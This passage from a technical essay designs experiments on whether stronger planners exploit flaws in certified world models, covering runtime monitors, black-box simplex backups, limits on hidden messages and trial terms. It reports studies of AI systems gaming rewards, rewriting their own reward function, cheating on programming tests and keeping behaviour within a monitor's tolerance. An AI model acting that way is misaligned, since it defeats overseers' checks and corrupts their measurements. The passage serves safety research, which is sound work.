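| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Experimenters should therefore vary how long an approval lasts separately from how far ahead the verifier checks. A verifier can approve one second of driving and still check that the robot can stop safely afterwards.

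### Keeping a way back to safety

Ammann recommends the *black-box simplex* design, a newer version of the simplex architecture. In the original architecture, engineers combine a powerful but unproven controller with a simple backup that they have proved safe, and a switch hands control to the backup when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

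Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to prove the backup safe in advance. At every step, the system does the following:

1. The planner proposes only the next command.
2. The backup controller adds commands that should bring the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.
3. The verifier checks the whole sequence against the world model.
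4. If the sequence passes, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the sequence it stored before.

The system starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, so it stays safe whatever the planner proposes. Planner strength does not appear in the proof. But Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system, the assumption the critics dispute.

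Their simulations show both the appeal of the design and its weak point. Neural networks steering fifteen F-16 aircraft across a circle caused a collision. With black-box simplex, the aircraft never came closer than 1,500.5 feet, against a required 1,500. With four aircraft the original system was already safe, and the new design cut the smallest separation from 5,342 to 1,600 feet because it intervened only when it had to. A planner under this design can use up almost the entire margin, so in the fifteen-aircraft case a model error of one foot could have led to a violation. (The standard for a near collision is 500 feet, so the specification included a generous margin of its own.)

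The same thing would happen in the warehouse. At 2 metres per second the faulty model predicts a stopping distance of 1 metre, so the verifier lets the robot drive on until it is 1 metre from the line. On the wet strip the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it ends up 60 centimetres inside the zone, further than the 40 centimetres in the original example. This error is in the model of the backup manoeuvre. If the model instead misplaces a shelf at the far end of the hall, the robot can still stop when its sensors detect the shelf. Experimenters should seed both kinds of error, because the main advantage of black-box simplex may be that it needs an accurate model of only one manoeuvre and its surroundings.

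The backup also limits what the planner may do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let a mobile robot switch between several backup controllers, which enlarged the region from which it could recover. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. Some systems have no harmless backup. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but shutting down an electricity grid, one of the applications Ammann suggests, is itself harmful. At least one task in the experiment should therefore have no safe way to stop.

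### How much warning a monitor gets

A runtime monitor can prevent harm only if it detects the error early enough to act. Suppose the robot has a second brake that would raise its deceleration on the wet strip from 1.25 to 2.5 metres per second squared. The robot starts braking 1.2 metres before the line at 2 metres per second, and the gap between its real and predicted speeds grows by 0.75 metres per second every second. To stop the robot before the line, the second brake has to engage within 0.47 seconds, by which time the gap has reached 0.35 metres per second. A monitor that tolerates a gap of 0.3 will therefore prevent the violation, while one that tolerates 0.4 will react too late, though the lower tolerance will also cause more false alarms.

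A monitor would not have prevented the collision of Aguilar Martín's cart at any tolerance, because the collision was the first observation that disagreed with the cart's model. The sharp errors that random tests tend to miss therefore also give a monitor no warning. Monitors are much better at catching gradual errors, but an acceptance test has a fair chance of finding those anyway. Monitors also miss anything that no sensor measures.

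An exact simulator lets the experimenters record each failing plan's *warning time*, which is the time from the first measurable disagreement between the model's predictions and the observations to the harm. If the backup needs more time than this to act, a better monitor would not help. The experimenters should report warning times separately for each planner strength, because a strong planner that operates close to every limit may leave less time. A worst-case planner could even choose plans that keep the observations within the monitor's tolerance. Checks on the plan itself, such as Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, can act earlier because they need no observations.

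### Limiting the planner's choice

When many plans pass the verifier, an untrusted planner can use the choice among them for its own purposes, for instance to hide a message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only valid one. The planner can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker version limits how much information the choice can carry.

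Requiring a proof that the answer is unique does little against ordinary model exploitation. If the task is to find the fastest certified route, the only valid answer may be the one across the wet strip, and the planner would be forced to choose it. Limiting the planner's choice works better if a trusted program draws, say, eight certified plans at random and lets the planner pick one. If 0.1 per cent of certified plans are unsafe, the chosen plan is unsafe at most 0.8 per cent of the time, however clever the planner is.

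Another option is to keep the planner close to actions that people have already tried. The main planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* chooses an action with probability proportional to

(frequency of the action in the data) × exp(predicted value / β).

Suppose drivers took the ordinary route 99 per cent of the time and the strip 1 per cent, and the model predicts that the strip is better by 2 units. The planner takes the strip about 7 per cent of the time if β is 1, and over 99 per cent of the time if β is 0.2. It never takes a route that is absent from the data, so it avoids untested shortcuts but cannot find new solutions.

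### A test of when to trust the model

The same paper has a test that experimenters could apply before the verifier sees a plan. It calls the result a certificate, but it concerns the quality of a decision and does not prove safety. The test compares the planner with each simple alternative, such as always pushing a block in the same direction, and computes

predicted advantage − (estimated model error × gap in the data).

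The gap is large when the planner and the alternative differ on actions that the training data rarely contain. For example, if the predicted advantage is 0.3 and the error is 0.1, a gap of 2 gives 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a gap of 5 gives 0.3 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.2. A decision passes if the result stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover.

In a simulated block-pushing task, 22 per cent of decisions passed the test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Selecting the same share of decisions by how good the predicted video looked gave an average regret of 0.49, worse than for the decisions left out. The test was rightly stricter when unusual actions were rarer in the training data: it passed 37 per cent of decisions when a quarter of the clips showed them, and 4 per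 cent when only one clip in 200 did. With the least varied data, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 left regret at about 0.75, while with more varied data the larger search could halve it.

The test addresses one of the critics' main worries, that a planner will head for places missing from the model's data. But average regret can be low even if the planner occasionally causes a disaster, and the test measures how well the data cover actions, but not the conditions in which they were taken. If drivers had crossed the strip thousands of times, always on dry days, the test would find no gap in the data, and the decision to cross could pass even on a wet day.

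### Repairing the model after each failure

Engineers would repair a model after an accident, so one arm of the experiment should let them do so after each failure. The experimenters then rerun every planner in new halls and plot the number of new failures per round. If a planner can exploit 20 flaws in a model and each repair removes one, the robot will cause 20 violations before all of them are fixed, and a stronger planner may find more flaws. The total number of failures matters as well as the final rate, because some failures are too harmful to allow even once. The experimenters should also count repairs that forbid the exact spot where the robot overran separately from repairs that add the effect of rain to the model, since only the second kind helps in another hall.

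The source of the new data matters. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, 300 new clips of actions missing from the data cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while the same number of clips of the actions that the model ranked best cut it only to 0.34. Repairing a model only where the planner has already failed resembles the second approach, so the engineers should be free to look elsewhere too. More frequent repairs are not always better. When Brorholt and colleagues updated their model every 250 training runs instead of every 2,000, unsafe runs rose from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent in the aircraft task. Near the gravity well, they fell from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the agent then earned almost nothing there.

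### Letting the auditors grow stronger too

A fixed model may also be unfair because proponents expect AI to help build and audit world models. By the time planners are much stronger, the auditors should be stronger as well. If A is the auditor's strength, the equation for the odds of an undetected unsafe plan becomes

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + β ln S − γ ln A.

When the planner and auditor improve by the same factor, the slope is β − γ. With the invented trial's β of 0.30 and a γ of 0.40, making the planner and auditor each ten times as strong cuts the odds by about a fifth. With a γ of 0.10, it raises them by about 60 per cent. The experimenters need to pair every planner with every auditor, because equally matched pairs would measure only the difference between β and γ.

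A more intelligent auditor may not be enough. GPT-5.4, for example, could not discover the cart's wall when neither the data nor the description gave any sign of it. The auditors should therefore be able to order new tests, as they would in practice. Some runs should use the same AI as planner and auditor, and others should use AIs from different developers, because a single system may miss the same problems in both roles or, as auditor, help itself cheat as planner. Ammann opposes fully automating the modelling for a similar reason, and wants human experts to be able to audit the result.

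### Safety at the price of usefulness

Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects every new command satisfies their definition of correctness. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested safety layers on a simulated car whose learned perception failed to notice an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane and harmless, the car finished all ten routes without a safety layer but only one with a strict layer, which kept stopping the car. A refined layer that used lane markings let it finish seven. That layer gets the markings from the unverified perception system, so the improvement depends on the added assumption that they are correct.

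Some of the loss in performance comes from rejecting a plan without telling the planner why. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues passed the obstacle's position to the planner, which changed lanes early enough to finish 29 of 39 routes.

The experimenters should therefore plot every result with useful work per task on one axis and undetected unsafe plans per task on the other. Each planner gets its own curve, with a point for each setting of the safeguard. A system that forbids everything is at zero on both axes. The baseline is rejecting plans at random. The strong planner in the earlier invented example delivered 2,700 parts with 27 unsafe plans, so blocking half its plans at random would leave about 1,350 parts and 13 or 14 unsafe plans. A monitor that does no better than this only slows the warehouse down. A monitor that leaves 2,000 deliveries and 7 unsafe plans is clearly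 useful, because random blocking would leave 20 unsafe plans for the same work.

The settings may also change once the system is in use. Jansen and colleagues loosened their shield whenever the agent stopped making progress and tightened it again afterwards. Warehouse managers would have the same incentive to loosen safeguards when work stalls, so one arm of the experiment should include a program that relaxes them each time deliveries fall below a target.

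## Which results would favour critics and which proponents

Critics and proponents can learn most from a trial if they say beforehand what they expect. They need to agree on a limit for undetected unsafe plans, such as one per 10,000 tasks, and on how much useful work the system has to do. The table lists the main possible results when planners of several strengths attempt the same tasks.

| Result | What it supports | The losing side's best reply |
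|---|---|---|
| The rate rises with planner strength despite all safeguards and good-faith certification | Critics | "The model was never sound" or "No competent builder would make that error" |
| The rate stays under the limit for every planner, including the worst-case one, and the system does useful work | Proponents | "The planner was too weak" or "The domain was a toy" |
| The rate is flat but above the limit | Critics on the quality of models, proponents on the effect of planner strength | Proponents: "Better auditing would fix it" |
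| The rate rises, but not when a runtime monitor is on | Proponents on the whole system, critics on certificates alone | Critics: "The monitor did all the work" |
| The rate rises only for seeded errors | Proponents, weakly | Critics: "There were too few natural errors to find" |
| The rate rises only when the planner is rewarded for certificates | Critics on likely commercial use, proponents on the basic design | Proponents: "Pay the planner differently" |
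| Better models lower the rate faster than stronger planners raise it | Proponents, while it lasts | Critics: "Planners will pull ahead" |
| The rate is low only when the system does little work | Critics | Proponents: "Nobody had tuned the safeguards" |

### When the rate rises

The worst result for proponents would be a rate of false certificates that rose with planner strength even though they had certified the model in good faith and switched on every safeguard. They could reply that the model was never sound, but that is true whenever a correct verifier issues a false certificate against a correct specification. The reply would also concede the point in dispute, which is whether careful people can tell a sound model from an unsound one before a planner uses it.

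A better reply is that no competent builder would make that error, which is sometimes true. The experimenters can test this by giving the model to ten outside teams who do not know the results, mixed in with models that have no known errors. If eight teams find the flaw, the builders were careless, but if only one does, competent builders could have missed it too. Experts who already know the answer can't judge this fairly, since many errors look elementary in hindsight. Tian and colleagues traced a mistake on the Wall task to a simple factor of two, which was still there when the developers released their data.

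A rise can also have a cause outside the model. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, let simulated robots plan with an exact simulator but scored the plans with a neural network trained on judgements about which of two recorded movements was better. On four of five tasks, the robots achieved less when they searched harder for plans that the network rated highly. A hopping robot's average total reward, for example, fell from 468 to 356. But in a control that used the true score, its reward also fell, from 575 to 396, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell over later. Without this control, readers would have blamed the network for a fault in the planner.

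Proponents could also object that the certificate covered the wrong property. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a certificate guaranteed that a planner would do equally well however the scene was rotated. The guarantee held, yet the planner found actions that the model wrongly predicted would reach the goal. It did not help to penalise plans on which five versions of the model disagreed. This objection is fair, and such failures should not count as false certificates.

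### When the rate stays low

If more planning did not break the world model, critics would probably first say that the planner was too weak. A larger budget does not always make a planner stronger. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned planner improved with up to eight rounds of refinement and hardly changed after that. A curve from 8 to 64 rounds might therefore be flat only because the planner had stopped improving. This objection fails if the planners' scores on separate, error-free tasks kept rising and the worst-case planner found the errors planted for it.

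Testing whether the domain was a toy is harder, and the choice of task can decide the result. Using versions of DINO-WM and the same search method, Tian and colleagues' planner lost about half of the problems it had solved on Wall, but none on a block-pushing task or in a maze. A critic who had picked Wall and a proponent who had picked the maze would both have been proved right. Bakshi and Bose's exception was a window-opening task, on which hard search raised the reward from 295 to at least 375.

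The word "toy" also mixes up two complaints, that a study did not measure what it meant to measure and that its findings would not hold elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on each separately. In one of those studies, Denison and colleagues trained language models in environments that were increasingly easy to game, and the models then occasionally rewrote their own reward function. The review calls the finding striking but notes that such training may not arise naturally. Likewise, a flat curve in a simulated warehouse could be reliable evidence about warehouses but poor evidence about hospitals. Critics could fairly limit the conclusion to domains no harder than the one tested, but they could not fairly dismiss the result if they had accepted the domain beforehand.

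If the rate were above the limit but stayed the same as planners got stronger, the result would partly support each side. The models would be too inaccurate to rely on, but a stronger planner would be no more dangerous than a weak one. Better auditing might then be enough, and the builders would not have to keep pace with improving planners.

### Mixed results

If the rise disappeared when the runtime monitor was on, proponents could claim success, since they always meant to use a monitor. The experimenters could check whether the monitor was alone responsible by running the same planners with the monitor but without the verifier. If the unverified plans were just as safe, the certificates added no safety. If the unverified plans did more harm, the verifier and monitor work together as proponents intended, at least for errors the monitor can detect early enough.

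A rise that appeared only for seeded errors might mean that careful builders' own mistakes seldom make plans look better than they are, or that the model contained hardly any natural errors. The number of natural errors that auditors eventually find helps to decide between these explanations. If a quarter of natural errors made plans look better, there would be a 56 per cent chance that neither of two errors did so, but only about a one in 100,000 chance that none of 40 did. The error on Wall already shows that planners can exploit natural errors in models that nobody has certified.

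If the rate rose only when the planner was rewarded for certificates, proponents could propose a different reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how much the choice of reward can matter. In one experiment, language models judged whether programs were correct. A model received a reward of b for answering "correct", which no test can confirm, and r for answering "buggy" and giving an input that made the program fail. If a fraction p of the model's inputs made buggy programs fail, answering honestly about a buggy program brought a higher average reward when p × r was greater than b. With p at 0.7, r had to be at least 1.43 times b.

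Bottman and Oblomkov ran similar experiments on logic puzzles and school mathematics. Runs well below the threshold usually ended with the model giving the dishonest answer almost every time, but no run above it did. However, when p × r was three times b, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Builders can therefore set the reward too high as well as too low, and critics could argue that a company in a hurry would miss the right range. One arm of the trial should let someone choose the reward as a business would, without seeing the safety results.

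Whether improving the model can offset a stronger planner seems to depend on the task. When Bakshi and Bose raised the number of judgements from 500 to 2,000, hard search went from harmful to helpful on a drawer-opening task but still cut the reward by more than half on a plate-sliding task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stronger verifier likewise reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

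Critics would also point to how fast planners improve. If planners became eight times as strong every year, and the slope were 0.30 as in the invented trial, the builders would have to improve the model enough each year to nearly halve the odds of an unsafe plan at any given planner strength to keep the overall rate steady. The experimenters should therefore record how long each improvement to the model took.

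Bakshi and Bose's safest remedy sacrifices some usefulness for safety. It limits the search according to how well the network ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. With this limit, the robots opened the drawer and slid the plate in every run, but they earned only 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they would have earned by imitating demonstrations without planning. Critics and proponents should therefore set the minimum for useful work by comparison with the best simple alternative, such as a warehouse robot on fixed routes. Proponents who might blame a poor result on untuned safeguards should tune them in separate halls before the trial.

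### Terms to agree beforehand

The bet on the unpickable lock is a small example of such an agreement, with deadlines, an arbiter and a minimum number of locks. A trial of planners needs answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Possible terms | Reply that the terms weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the model? | A team that proponents choose, which approves the model in writing before any plan runs | "No competent builder would make that error" |
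| Who picks the planner? | Critics, within an agreed computing budget | "The planner was too weak" |
| Who picks the domain? | A random draw from a list that both sides accept | "The domain was a toy" |
| How useful must the system be? | At least 20 per cent more deliveries than a robot on fixed routes | "It is safe because it does nothing" |
| When does the trial stop? | After a fixed number of tasks per planner | "You stopped when the figures suited you" |

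The stopping rule matters because repeated checking produces false alarms. If the experimenters test for a rise after each of five equal batches and stop at the first result significant at the 5 per cent level, they will report a change about 14 per cent of the time when there is none. They can avoid this by testing once at the end or by using a stricter threshold at each check.

All planners should also get the same tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI agents cheated more often as tasks got harder, in most of the models and games tested. A business would probably give its strongest planner the hardest jobs, so that planner could have a higher failure rate even if planner strength made no difference.

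Neither side should treat accuracy on held-out data as evidence that a model is ready. Bakshi and Bose's most accurate network agreed with 97 per cent of the held-out human judgements, yet when the planner searched hard for plans that the network rated highly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The likely cause was the pairs that people had found too similar to judge. The planner had to choose between similar plans, and the human judgements did not contain the information needed to tell which was better. An acceptance test that both sides could trust would use plans like those the planner proposes.

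*EvalSafetyGap* lists further details that a defensible report on exploitation should state, including the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the AI could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. If the experimenters settle these points only after seeing the results, either side can choose the answer that suits it.

### How far one result should move a reader

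Suppose a reader is undecided about whether stronger planners make certified plans more dangerous in settings like the warehouse, despite all safeguards. Critics say they do, and proponents say they don't. Before the trial, the reader estimates how likely each result would be if the critics are right and if the proponents are right. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if critics are right | Probability if proponents are right | Belief in the critics' hypothesis afterwards |
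|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rise | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Flat and under the limit | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Mixed or unclear | 40% | 35% | 53% |

The reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the critics are right, then multiplies them by the ratio of the result's probability if the critics are right to its probability if the proponents are right. A clear rise is eight times as likely if the critics are right, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. A flat curve changes the odds less, to 1 to 3. It has a fair chance of appearing even if the critics are right, since the planners may have been too weak or the flaws too rare.

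The agreed terms affect these probabilities. If critics chose the planner and it found all the planted errors, the reader might lower the chance of a flat curve under the critics' hypothesis from 20 to 8 per cent. A flat curve would reduce belief in that hypothesis to 12 per cent instead of 25. But if critics had also built the model, a clear rise would be easier to dismiss. If the reader saw a 25 per cent chance of a clear rise even with proponents right, belief in the critics' hypothesis would increase only to 62 per cent.

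Repeating the trial with the same planner would add little. If the first curve was flat because the planner was too weak, the second will be flat for the same reason. Testing a new planner or a new kind of error would be more informative.

The result is also weaker evidence about broader claims. Proponents hope that certified models will hold for much more powerful AI in settings such as medicine. A flat curve in a warehouse might have a 50 per cent chance of appearing if they are right and a 40 per cent chance if they are wrong. Seeing one would then raise an undecided reader's confidence in the broader claim only from 50 to 56 per cent.

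### Sudden changes with capability

Readers who extend a curve beyond the strongest planner tested assume that nothing changes abruptly. An early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), gives reason to doubt this. It trained agents in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game, using nine rewards that differed somewhat from the true goals. With five of the nine, larger neural networks did worse on the true goal, and in four of these cases the change was sudden.

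In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never completed its journey. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from observed trends would not catch every such failure. Their agents were small by today's standards, and the faults were in the rewards, not in a world model.

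Later research suggests that some sudden changes come from how researchers score results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues on abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. When measured on a continuous scale instead of as right or wrong, the improvement was smooth and predictable. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that some abilities do depend on a threshold in how well a model predicts text.

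A count of false certificates is also a right-or-wrong score. If a weak planner's robot stops 30 centimetres short of the line, a medium one's 15 and a strong one's 3, the count is zero for all three, even though a still stronger planner's robot may well cross the line. Experimenters should therefore record the distance as well. Tian and colleagues measured something similar on Wall, where 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs after 10 iterations, but only 44 per cent did after 20. Such measurements would not give early warning of an error like the wall missing from the cart's model.

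An AI system may also learn to exploit a flaw before it does so regularly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a language model began cheating regularly on programming tests around training step 164. The researchers also questioned earlier versions directly, and by about step 103 the answers showed signs that the model could work out how to cheat. Some versions that did well on these questions cheated less than 5 per cent of the time, but 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore warns that tests of intermediate versions offer limited assurance about the final model.

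Greater ability can also make exploitation less likely. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic experiment, at one reward level, all three runs that started from the basic model turned to exploitation, while none of the three that started from a model already trained to produce valid proofs did.

### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know beforehand where more optimisation will turn harmful. That point depends on how often the measure and the real goal differ very widely. Calculating those differences would require an exact statement of the goal, which nobody can write for human preferences. The paper therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, for instance by stopping training early to leave a safety margin.

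Two recent studies predicted such points. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the training step at which at least half of a language model's answers to programming tasks would exploit a loophole. They fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a small model and applied it to a model almost seven times as large. Its typical error was 11.3 per cent, against 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Before three of their runs had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a 4 to 13 per cent chance that each would recover its honesty in time, and none of them did.

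Maier and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. But both predictions relied on knowing the loophole and being able to recognise failures. Deng and colleagues also needed earlier runs in which models had already cheated. Experimenters with an exact simulator have this information for seeded errors. For a natural error that nobody has noticed, there are no labelled failures to learn from, so Maier and colleagues' argument still holds.

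### Beyond the strongest planner tested

A perfect safety record is weak evidence about how safe stronger planners would be. Suppose a planner picks the best of 1,000 certified plans on each of 5,000 tasks, and none of its choices is unsafe. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.06 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the extreme case where flawed plans always outrank safe ones, up to six in ten million certified plans could be flawed. A planner that picks the best of a million plans would then fail up to 45 per cent of the time. If the errors do not affect predicted value, the limit stays at 0.06 per cent, but we cannot tell from the record which case applies.

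Bakshi and Bose prove a related result for a planner that picks the top-rated of N plans. The chosen plan's real advantage over an average plan can fall short of the predicted one by as much as √(N − 1) times the spread of the errors among the plans. That factor is about 16 for 256 plans and 160 for 25,600. The predicted advantage usually grows much more slowly, so a guarantee based only on the spread of the errors soon fails to ensure that the chosen plan is better than average.

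Both calculations assume that the stronger planner draws more plans from the same source. The record sets no limit on a planner that looks further ahead or invents new kinds of plan. The trial may also be out of date when it ends, because planners will have improved.

Experimenters can partly make up for this by giving today's planners access to the exact simulator. With that access, a worst-case planner may find flaws that only a much stronger planner would find without it. If it finds none, the flat curve deserves more trust. Field trials have no exact simulator, so operators would have to be more cautious. They could approve the system only for planners no stronger than those tested, and repeat the trial before connecting a stronger one. To do this, they would need to measure a new planner's strength before it acts.
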